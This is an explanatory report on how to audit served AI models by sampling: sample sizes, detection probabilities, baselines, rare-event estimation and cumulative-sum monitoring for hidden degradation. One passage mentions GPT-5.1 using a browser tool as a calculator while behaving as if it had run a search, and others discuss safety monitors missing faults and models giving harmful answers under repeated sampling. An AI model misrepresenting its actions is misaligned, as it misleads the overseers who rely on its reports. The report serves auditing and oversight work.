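# Auditing AI models by sampling: how many to inspect, when, and what a clean result shows about hidden degradation

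## What is a sampling audit of AI models, and what is it meant to find?

In a sampling audit of AI models, an auditor inspects some members of a larger group and draws a conclusion about the whole group. This group is called the *population*, and its members may be models, saved copies or running services. Each member that the auditor could select for inspection is a *unit*. The auditor may be a regulator, a researcher, a customer or a team inside the company that built the models.

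The audits in this report look for *hidden degradation*, an unannounced decline in quality or safety that users cannot see without testing. For example, a chatbot might give slightly worse medical answers than it did six months ago, or refuse dangerous requests slightly less often than the version its developer tested before release. Any one answer looks normal, so the decline shows only when somebody compares many answers with earlier ones.

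Inspection by sampling is older than AI. Factories judge a batch of goods by testing a few items from it, and nuclear safeguards inspectors check a selection of the material that a state has declared. Some tests of stockpiled weapons destroy them, so engineers can take only a few apart and must infer the condition of the rest, as Coggeshall (2021) describes for the United States stockpile in *Weapons surveillance*. Testing an AI model does not use it up, but auditors have limited money, time and access.

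### Checkpoints, deployments and endpoints

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists mainly of its *weights*, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. A checkpoint is a file that has to be loaded onto a machine and run before it can produce text.

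A *deployment* is a model as it runs for users, including its serving software, its settings and the provider's standing instructions. An *endpoint* is the network address where a provider serves a model to paying or public users. A customer who sends a question to an endpoint sees only the answer, not the system that produced it.

One model name can cover many deployments. The AI company Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips and offers them through its own service and those of Amazon and Google, according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Each family of chips needs its own optimizations, and the company aims for users not to notice the difference. An auditor who has tested Claude on one platform has to rely on the company having met that aim on the others.

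Inspecting every model endpoint closely and constantly would be too expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, counted 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a single gateway through which customers reach models from more than 60 providers. They also calculated that a modest test built on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, which would not measure safety, would cost about $332 a year to run every hour on one endpoint at the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At that price, testing all 813 endpoints would cost roughly $270,000 a year.

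### Why a served model can change without notice

Many providers offer "version-pinned" endpoints, whose fixed version name indicates that the model behind them will stay the same, but much can change under that name. Software developers rely on the model staying the same, and researchers need it to in order to repeat their experiments. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the provider continues to serve it.

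The weights themselves can change because the provider has trained the model further or replaced it with another. The provider can also keep the same model but store each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. This is called *quantization*, and it makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of how customers can audit model gateways, singles out serving a 4-bit copy in place of the 16-bit reference as the cheat with a cost motive.

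Other changes can affect a model's output without altering its weights. Large services spread requests over many machines, and a routing error can send some requests to machines with the wrong configuration. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists software versions, the choice of chip and compiler optimizations as things that affect the output. In one fault Anthropic has described, a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

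Adding a sentence to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the provider places ahead of each conversation, can also change a model's behaviour overnight. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which X users met a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were later attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Default settings matter too. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "effort" of its programming tool Claude Code, which sets how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a dialog in the product explained the change, so this decline was not strictly hidden. Most users kept the new default, and some of them complained that the tool had become less intelligent.

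Few of these changes need bad intent. Many people suspect that providers quietly switch to lighter models at busy hours, but Chauvin and colleagues say only that some providers might do this, and Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. In June 2026, however, Anthropic planned to weaken its model Claude Fable 5's answers to requests aimed at building rival frontier models, in a way that "will not be visible to the user", as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. It dropped the secrecy about a day after the announcement, under heavy criticism.

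Chauvin and colleagues measured how often served models change by querying 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year of observation. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Their method detects that a model's output has shifted, but not why or whether the model became better or worse, and only some of the changes it counts will be degradations.

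### Two kinds of hidden degradation

Degradation can affect a few units or be spread across all of them. Auditors need to know which kind they are looking for, because a sample that is good at finding one can be nearly useless for finding the other.

When some units have degraded and the rest are sound, the problem is measured by the *defect share*, the fraction of units that have degraded. One example is a routing fault that Anthropic found in 2025. From 5 August, some requests for its model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. For an auditor, each request amounted to drawing one server from the pool. A hundred random requests in early August would have reached a wrong server less than once on average. When the defect share is this small, an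 auditor has to draw more units to have a good chance of finding a bad one.

An *average shift* is a decline that affects every unit slightly, so no single unit stands out. Anthropic caused one in April 2026 when it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests and found one on which the line lowered scores by 3 percent for two different models. Any session an auditor picked with this prompt would have had the fault, but it would have been hard to recognize. A model that answers 80 percent of a certain kind of question correctly will score between 76 and 84 on a fresh set of 100 in about three runs out of four, so a fall from 80 to 77 is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Inspecting more copies of the model does not solve this by itself. The auditor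 needs many more questions and an earlier score for comparison.

A small drop in every unit and a large drop in a few can lower the average by the same amount. Suppose every unit in one population loses 3 points on a test, while in another population 5 percent of the units lose 60 points and the rest lose none. The average falls by 3 points in both. An auditor who picks three units and tests each with thousands of questions will catch the uniform drop, but will miss the bad 5 percent about six times in seven because none of the three is bad. If the auditor instead asks 300 units one question each, the sample will include about 15 bad units, but the auditor may well fail to recognize them from a single right or wrong answer each.

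The same technical cause can produce either kind of degradation. Compressed weights create an average shift if a provider serves them to everyone, and a defect share if it serves them for one request in ten. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* studies the second case by mixing answers from a 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy in controlled proportions and calculating how many queries an auditor needs to detect the mixing.

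### How an audit succeeds or fails

The *detection probability* of an audit is the chance that it raises an alarm if a degradation of a stated size is present. For bad units, this depends on the chance that the sample includes one and on *test sensitivity*, the chance that inspecting a degraded unit reveals the fault. If an audit has a 90 percent chance of drawing one bad unit, and the test reveals the fault half the time, the detection probability is 45 percent.

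A test that detects gross faults may miss subtle ones, so its sensitivity is easy to overrate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three statistical methods for detecting that a provider has replaced a model with a compressed copy. None of them reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, two of the three models tested. An auditor using these methods on those two models could have sampled only compressed copies and still reported a clean result. A test for differences in output does not show whether 8-bit compression does any harm that users would care about.

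A *false alarm* is an alarm raised although nothing has degraded. A test that gives one false alarm in a hundred runs would, if applied every hour to 189 endpoints, produce about 45 a day, too many to follow up. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a very high threshold in their own monitoring. They reported a change only when the difference between two successive days of answers was large in absolute terms and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of scatter.) Such a high threshold prevents nearly all false alarms, but it also misses smaller real changes. An auditor has to trade false alarms against missed changes, and only more data reduces both.

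Auditors need to know how often their method raises false alarms before they can tell whether an alarm reflects the model or noise in the method. One way to measure this is to test a model against itself. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared two independent runs of the same 16-bit model and found apparent differences in at most 3 percent of queries, below the false-positive level of about 5 percent that it uses as a floor.

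Every test for decline also needs a *baseline*, meaning earlier measurements or a fixed reference copy with which the auditor compares a unit. In the procedure from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the user first records how the endpoint behaves and later looks for departures from that record. A model can get much worse over a year without any two consecutive days looking different, so an auditor who compares each day only with the day before can miss a slow decline that a fixed reference would reveal.

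Missing or mismatched baselines also make public arguments hard to settle. When developers complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude had got worse, some pointed to falling benchmark scores. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks and that the differences were small where the sets overlapped. The scores therefore could not establish whether Claude had got worse.

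### The form of the claim

An auditor who has found nothing wrong wants to turn that into a statement on which others can rely. The useful form is this:

> If a degradation of size D were present, this audit would have found it within time T with probability C.

D is the smallest degradation that the claim covers. For bad units, it is the share that are defective, with a rule for what counts as bad. For an average shift, it is a drop of a stated number of points on a named test. T is the longest time allowed between the start of the degradation and the alarm, and C is the probability of detection. Coggeshall reports that the American weapons laboratories use a rule of this kind, with D set at 10 percent, T at two years and C at 90 percent. A provider of AI services might want to claim that if one in twenty of its servers ran the wrong configuration, its audit would have a 95 percent probability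 of finding this within a week.

If the claim omits D, it may hold only for failures so large that users would have noticed them anyway. Without T, an audit that finds the fault three years after it began still satisfies the claim. If C is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the audit was almost certain to find the fault or would do so only by luck.

A detection probability of 90 percent means that the audit has a 90 percent chance of finding a degradation of a given size if it is present, not that a model that passes has a 90 percent chance of being sound. Suppose 90 of 100 providers hide a degradation of size D, and an audit catches nine in ten of them and never raises a false alarm. It catches 81 and clears the other 9 along with the 10 sound providers, so 9 of its 19 clean results are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 hid such a degradation, the same audit would give 91 clean results,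 and only 1 would be wrong. How far a clean result can be trusted therefore depends on how likely degradation was to begin with, which the audit alone cannot establish.

C also depends on unstated conditions. The auditor must have sampled from the whole population in a way that gave bad units a fair chance of being picked, and the units must behave the same under inspection as in ordinary use.

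## How many models must be inspected to find a hidden fault?

An auditor can report a bad unit only after drawing one, so the size of the sample depends on the chance of drawing at least one. Suppose that a share p of a large population is bad and the auditor picks units at random. Each pick misses the bad units with probability 1 − p, so n picks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection probability C is what remains:

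> C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For now this assumes that inspecting a bad unit always reveals its fault. If one unit in ten is bad, 10 picks have a 65 percent chance of including a bad one and 22 picks have a 90 percent chance. To find the sample size for a chosen C, the auditor turns the formula round, using natural logarithms, and rounds up:

> n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one bad unit, an auditor must inspect 22 units if 10 percent are bad, 45 if 5 percent are bad and 230 if 1 percent are bad. When the fraction of bad units, p, is small, the number to inspect is about 2.3/p for a 90 percent chance and 3/p for a 95 percent chance.

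In early August 2025, during Anthropic's routing fault, an auditor who could recognize every misrouted answer would have had to check 287 random requests for a 90 percent chance of finding one. During the fault's worst hour, 14 requests would have been enough for the same chance.

The formula does not include population size, so a random sample of 22 checks 100,000 servers as well as it checks 1,000.

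### Small populations

A company that runs only 20 deployments of a model needs a different calculation, because the auditor will not inspect the same one twice. Every sound unit that leaves the pool makes the next pick a little more likely to be bad. If D of N units are bad, the exact detection probability for n picks is:

> C = 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

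Sampling saves little work in a population as small as 20 deployments. If 2 of the 20 are bad, inspecting 13 gives an 89 percent chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 14 gives 92 percent. If only one is bad, inspecting n deployments gives an n/20 chance of finding it, so the auditor has to inspect 18 to reach 90 percent.

### The rule for the American nuclear stockpile

The United States has used this arithmetic for decades to look for defects in its nuclear weapons. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, sets out in full the rule that Coggeshall reports. The rule, called 90/90/2, requires a 90 percent chance of finding, within two years, a defect present in 10 percent of the weapons. The second 90 is the percentage of sound weapons. The required sample is 11 for a population of 20 to 23 weapons and rises to 22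 for populations of 532 or more. A stricter rule applies during production, when inspectors look for manufacturing faults. It requires a 90 percent chance of finding a defect present in 5 percent of the weapons, which takes a sample of between 14 and 45.

For small populations, the table's samples are smaller than the exact formula gives. If 2 weapons in 20 are defective, a sample of 11 has only an 81 percent chance of including one. The table's sample sizes fit a population in which the number of defective weapons is one more than a tenth of the total. With 3 defective in 20, a sample of 11 has a 93 percent chance, and with 5 in 40, the table's sample of 14 has almost exactly a 90 percent chance. An auditor who used the table for a small set of AI deployments would get less protection than the rule's name implies.

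For a large population, inspecting 22 weapons over two years means inspecting 11 a year. Raboin calculates that one year's inspections have a 69 percent chance of finding a defect present in 10 percent of the weapons. The full two-year sample has a 90 percent chance, which falls to 85 percent with 18 weapons and 77 percent with 14.

Raboin objects to the way the rule counts time, because a longer deadline can make a programme look better even though it inspects fewer weapons each year. If the laboratories inspected 9 weapons a year instead of 11 but took three years instead of two, they would inspect 27 weapons by the deadline, and the detection probability would rise to 94 percent. But the chance of finding the defect in any one year would drop from 69 to 62 percent, and the defect might stay in the stockpile for an extra year. Raboin recommends always reporting the yearly chance together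 with the cumulative chance over the weapon's life.

The objection applies equally to AI audits. A provider can raise C as high as it likes by lengthening T, so two detection probabilities are comparable only if they cover the same period. The calculation also assumes that the defect is at full size from the first day, so it doesn't fit a fault that grows over time.

Official accounts of the rule differ slightly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* reports a talk by Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories. It says that Sandia tests about 13 weapons of each family a year and that testing more would be wasteful. But 13 a year makes 26 in two years, which is four more than the formula requires and gives a 94 percent chance of finding the fault. *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero*, a set of Sandia slides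 by Fernandez (2011), describes a "90-10-3" method with a three-year period. Fernandez calls this method inefficient and would rather choose the mix of flight, laboratory and component tests by comparing each test's value with its cost.

### Allowing for a few defects

Under the stockpile rule, a single defective weapon counts as a finding. That standard is too strict for many AI systems, which make some mistakes even when nothing has gone wrong. If 1 percent of a system's outputs are normally defective, an auditor who samples 22 outputs will find at least one defect, and raise a false alarm, about a fifth of the time.

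Manufacturers deal with this through *acceptance sampling*. The inspector draws n items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective, where c is the *acceptance number*. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the *supplier's risk* is the chance of rejecting a good one. The international standard ISO 2859-1 has tables for finding n and c from the batch size and the acceptable level of defects.

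Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research*, compared several such plans for AI systems that analyse medical images in Moscow's hospitals. The plans sampled processed images, so they tested a model's work over a period. Experts had to review each image by hand, and a batch for one reporting period held 1,000 to 100,000 images. A good batch had 1 percent defects and a bad one 10 percent, and the inspectors would accept a batch with up to two defects in the sample.

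| Images reviewed | Risk of accepting a bad batch | Risk of rejecting a good batch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 11% | 1% |
| 80 | 1% | 5% |
| 138 | 0% | 16% |

Chetverikov and colleagues wanted a consumer's risk of at most 10 percent and a supplier's risk of at most 5 percent, and chose a sample of 80 images. The largest sample in the table, 138 images, has a higher supplier's risk because even a good batch contains some defects, and a sample that large will often include more than the two allowed. A larger sample therefore needs a higher acceptance number.

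The article's comparison probably makes ISO 2859-1 look unfairly excessive. The plans taken from the standard called for 125 or 500 images, depending on the batch. The article says these plans correspond to an acceptable defect level of 10 percent, but the supplier's risks it quotes for them, 11.8 and 9.02 percent, match the formula's results for 0.1 percent. If 0.1 percent is the correct level, the ISO plans were testing for a limit a hundred times stricter than the article states.

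### When the test can miss the fault

The formula holds only if inspecting a bad unit always reveals the fault. If the test's sensitivity is only s, the auditor replaces p with p × s.

Sensitivity depends largely on how many prompts the auditor sends. Suppose that a bad deployment gives a recognizably faulty answer to a fraction q of test prompts, while a sound one never does. The chance that k different prompts produce at least one faulty answer is:

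> s = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The table shows what this means when 10 percent of deployments are bad, a bad one fails on 2 percent of prompts, and the auditor wants a 90 percent chance of detection.

| Prompts per deployment (k) | Sensitivity (s) | Deployments needed (n) | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1,151 | 1,151 |
| 10 | 18% | 125 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 64% | 36 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 87% | 26 | 2,600 |
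| 200 | 98% | 23 | 4,600 |

Sending one prompt per deployment (k = 1) uses the fewest prompts but requires access to more than a thousand deployments, so the best plan depends on what access costs. If access to one more deployment costs as much as sending 100 prompts, the plan with k = 1 costs the equivalent of about 116,000 prompts, the plan with k = 50 costs 5,400, and the plan with k = 200 costs 6,900. The cheapest plan in the table is k = 100, at 5,200. An outside customer may be unable to choose k, because a service that spreads requests over many machines can send each prompt to a different one.

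The prompts should all be different. If a fault appears every time on 2 percent of possible prompts and never on the rest, fifty different random prompts have a 64 percent chance of triggering it, while one random prompt sent fifty times has a 2 percent chance.

Other faults appear only some of the time, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and repeating the prompt helps to find them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Two of the models also swapped places in the safety ranking once the number of answers per request passed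 about 1,000.

All five models gave some harmful answers although nobody had tampered with them, which also undermines the assumption that a sound deployment never shows the fault. For behaviour of this kind, a single bad answer doesn't show that a model has degraded, and the auditor has to compare how often bad answers occur now with how often they occurred before.

### When every unit has become slightly worse

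An average shift calls for the same kind of comparison. The auditor needs enough trials, meaning scored answers to test questions, to tell the old success rate from the new one. If the old rate is a and the new rate is b, the standard approximation for the number of independent trials on each side is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, counting apparent changes in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the detection probability at 80 percent. The terms in square brackets measure the random scatter in the two scores. For a fall from 80 to 75 percent, the formula gives about 1,090 trials before and 1,090 after. Raising the detection probability to 90 percent changes the 0.84 to 1.28 and requires about 1,460 trials before and 1,460 after.

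Because the drop is squared, detecting a small decline takes many trials. Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent takes about 2,900 trials on each side. A long-standing baseline reduces the number of new trials needed. If the auditor already knew the old rate exactly, detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent would take about 530.

Much larger savings come from asking the old and new versions the same questions. If each version gets different questions, the score can fall just because the second set was harder. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, applies a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for before-and-after comparisons. The auditor ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. If quality has not changed, the new version should get about half of the remaining questions, the *flips*,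 right. If it gets clearly more than half of them wrong, it has degraded.

The scatter in the comparison now depends on the share of questions that flip, f, and the number of questions needed is roughly:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / (a − b)²

Suppose that accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent because 7.5 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 2.5 percent go from wrong to right. About 310 questions are enough to detect the drop if both versions answer the same ones, compared with 1,090 per version if each answers different ones. In the typical case that Kübler and colleagues describe, where accuracy is near 50 percent and 10 percent of answers flip, using the same questions reduces the variance of the difference in accuracy to a fifth.

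The method was tested on compressed and otherwise altered versions of several open models. Rerunning the same model on the same questions flipped 1.3 percent of the answers because of rounding errors in the computation, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8 percent. The test flagged none of these harmless changes, but it did flag a version of Llama-3.3 70B whose accuracy had fallen by 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions.

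In that last result, two of the three variants of the test were significant at the 5 percent level. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any one of them is. A single success does not show how often the test would detect such a fall. By their formula, the main variant would detect a true fall of 0.3 points in this setting about two times in three. Raising that to nine times in ten would take about 40,000 questions.

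An auditor can catch more flips per question by dropping questions whose answers never flip between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. A reduced set of little more than half the questions kept 86 percent of the flips caused by 4-bit compression. However, a score on the reduced set no longer measures the model's general accuracy.

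### How to read a clean sample

The reliability that engineers can claim from a clean sample depends on the confidence they require. Raboin gives the example of a weapon component that must work 99.9 percent of the time. After 693 tests without a failure, engineers can claim that reliability at 50 percent confidence, the level now used for American nuclear weapons. At 90 percent confidence, the level used earlier, they would need about 2,300 clean tests. With only 693, they could claim just 99.67 percent reliability at that level.

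The probability that the component is good enough is not the same as any of these confidence levels, because it also depends on the *prior*, the auditor's judgement of how likely degradation was before the inspection. If the audit never gives false alarms and has a 90 percent chance of detecting a degradation of size D, a clean result divides the prior odds of that degradation by ten.

Auditors often want to allow for any defect share from zero to 100 percent, not just one particular share. If an auditor's starting assumption, or prior, treats all shares as equally likely, then after 22 clean inspections the auditor should put the chance that more than 10 percent of units are bad at 9 percent. With *Jeffreys' prior*, another common choice that gives extra weight to shares near zero and near 100 percent, the chance is 3 percent. This threefold difference comes entirely from the prior, so an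 auditor who reports a probability that all is well should also state the prior.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) stated nearly all the conditions behind their claim about a clean sample in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in 0.00286 percent or more of its ChatGPT conversations, about 1 in 35,000. They then examined about 700,000 conversations from after the release. They assumed that there would be no more than 10 new types and that their audit would notice any type that occurred at least 10 times. To keep the total risk of missing a new type at 5 percent, they accepted a 0.5 percent risk for each one. A type that occurs once in 35,000 conversations will appear 20 times on average in 700,000, and has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

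The audit found no new type. Requiring 10 occurrences weakened the claim, because the same conversations would have covered behaviours almost four times rarer if the audit could be relied on to notice a single occurrence. But Williams and colleagues support even the assumption about 10 occurrences with only one earlier case, in which their method would have caught GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up among a million (the chance is about 10 percent).

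### Faults too rare for plain sampling

Some failures matter even at such rates, because popular models answer so many questions. A model that safely handles 99.999 percent of requests fails 10 times in a million, while one that safely handles 99.9 percent fails 1,000 times. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this comparison to explain why ordinary evaluations are too coarse. Confirming the 99.999 percent figure with 90 percent confidence would take about 230,000 prompts without a failure, by the formula at the start of this section.

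Measuring such a rate takes far more samples than confirming that it is below a limit. To obtain reliable reference values, *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts, so that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 500 times per prompt. This was possible only with a very small model and answers of at most 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

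Researchers have therefore turned to *importance sampling*, an old technique that makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for this. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of the weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would give harmful answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where plain sampling would usually have produced no harmful answers. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

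*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies the same idea to the inputs by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep shifting their effort towards half-finished answers that look likely to end badly, without changing the model. They judge this from the model's internal states, so a developer can use their method, like that of Angell and colleagues, but a customer who sees only the answers cannot.

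*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, generates variations on them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produced extremely long answers, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

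Auditors can also extrapolate from a small set of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They fit a line to the ten highest values, on a scale where extreme values should fall roughly on a line, and extend it to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time, the kind of error that would lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones.

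Estimates of the probability of very rare events can also be too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, reports that a method based on rescaling a model's internal activations mainly overestimates the rarest events. An auditor who relied on this method could raise alarms about models that are safer than estimated.

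All these methods reduce the number of prompts an auditor needs for each model, but they cannot reveal a fault in a deployment the auditor has not inspected. If a tenth of a large population of deployments is faulty, an auditor with a perfect test must still inspect 22 of them for a 90 percent chance of finding a faulty one.

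## How often must inspections take place to catch a slow decline?

The two-year stockpile rule does not account for faults that start in a few units and then spread, as many do. Early inspections will probably miss such a fault, and by the time an inspection is likely to find it, many users will already have encountered it.

Suppose that a fault reaches 1 percent of a large population of deployments after one month, 2 percent after two months, and so on. At the end of each month an auditor inspects five deployments at random, with a test that always reveals the fault. The inspection in month t misses it with probability (1 − t/100)⁵, so the chance of having found it by month T is:

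> C = 1 − [0.99 × 0.98 × … × (1 − T/100)]⁵

A second auditor inspects the same number of deployments per year, but visits once a quarter and inspects 15 each time.

| Month | Deployments degraded | Found by then, 5 a month | Found by then, 15 a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% | 0% |
| 3 | 3% | 26% | 37% |
| 4 | 4% | 40% | 37% |
| 5 | 5% | 53% | 37% |
| 6 | 6% | 66% | 75% |
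| 7 | 7% | 76% | 75% |
| 8 | 8% | 84% | 75% |
| 9 | 9% | 90% | 94% |

By month 9, when 9 percent of deployments are degraded, the monthly auditor has a 90 percent chance of having caught the fault. The month 9 inspection alone would have a 38 percent chance, so most of the 90 percent comes from earlier visits. The quarterly auditor is ahead in months 3, 6 and 9 because it makes all 15 of its draws at the end of the quarter, when the fault is most widespread. It falls behind between visits, and by month 5 its chance is 37 percent, against 53 percent for the monthly auditor.

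The *detection delay*, the time from the start of a degradation to the alarm, averages 5.6 months for the monthly auditor and 5.9 for the quarterly one. For a fault this slow, the number of inspected units matters more than the number of visits. Frequent visits help more against sudden faults. If 10 percent of deployments become faulty at the same time, just after both auditors have visited, the monthly auditor takes 2.4 months on average to detect the fault and the quarterly auditor takes 3.8.

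Harm grows faster than the delay, because a spreading fault affects more users every month. In this example, a fault found after nine months has caused four times as much degraded service as one found after four and a half. Halving the delay takes roughly four times as many inspections, however, because fewer deployments are faulty early on. If the auditor inspects 20 deployments a month instead of five, the chance of finding the fault is 87 percent by month 4 and 95 percent by month 5.

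An assurance claim about a spreading fault should therefore state how fast it spreads. If the fault spreads by three percentage points a month instead of one, an auditor inspecting five deployments a month has a 90 percent chance of finding a degraded one by month 5, but 15 percent of deployments are degraded by then.

### The price of looking often

The test in this example never gives a false alarm, so extra inspections only take more money and time. Tests that compare scores do give false alarms, and each extra comparison adds another chance of one. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). With weekly tests, the chance over a year is 93 percent.

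The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. An auditor who wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a year of monthly tests can run each one at about the 0.4 percent significance level. But each monthly test for a fall from 80 to 75 percent would then need about 1,900 trials in each of the two samples instead of 1,090, by the formula for comparing two success rates.

Treating each month separately also wastes information. Twelve scores that are all slightly low are strong evidence of a decline, even if no single one is low enough to raise an alarm.

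### The cumulative-sum chart

The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, collects this evidence in a running total. After each test, the auditor takes the shortfall of the score from the baseline, subtracts a fixed allowance k and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, the auditor sets it to zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a threshold h:

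> Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + baseline − scoreₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

The allowance keeps the total near zero while the model is sound. Auditors usually set it to half the drop they want to catch quickly. Resetting the total to zero stops a run of good weeks from offsetting and hiding a later decline.

Suppose that a model normally gets 80 percent of questions right, and the auditor gives it 100 fresh questions a week. The weekly score then has a standard deviation of 4 points. To catch a 4-point drop, the auditor sets k to 2 points and h to 20 points, five times the standard deviation. In this invented series, the model gets worse after week 5:

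| Week | Score | Shortfall minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 79 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 77 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 83 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 77 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 74 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 78 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 73 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 76 | 2 | 12 |
| 11 | 74 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 | 75 | 3 | 19 |
| 13 | 73 | 5 | 24 (alarm) |

A simpler chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart, checks each score separately and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. Here a score would have to fall below 68, so the chart would have raised no alarm in any of the 13 weeks.

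A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the two charts by their *average run length*, the average number of tests before an alarm. Its figures are for charts that look for change in both directions. Converted to the weekly test above, they are:

| True drop | Shewhart chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 2 points | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
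| 4 points | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 8 points | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 12 points | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The cumulative sum finds small drops about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large drops, so many inspectors run both. Lowering the cumulative sum's threshold from 20 to 16 points would reduce the average delay in detecting a 4-point drop from 10.4 to 8.4 weeks, but false alarms would occur every 168 weeks on average instead of every 465.

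These figures assume that the whole drop happens at once. If accuracy instead falls by a quarter of a point a week, the total starts to climb only after week 8, when the shortfall exceeds the allowance. Ignoring chance variation, the alarm goes off in week 21, when the model has lost a little over 5 points.

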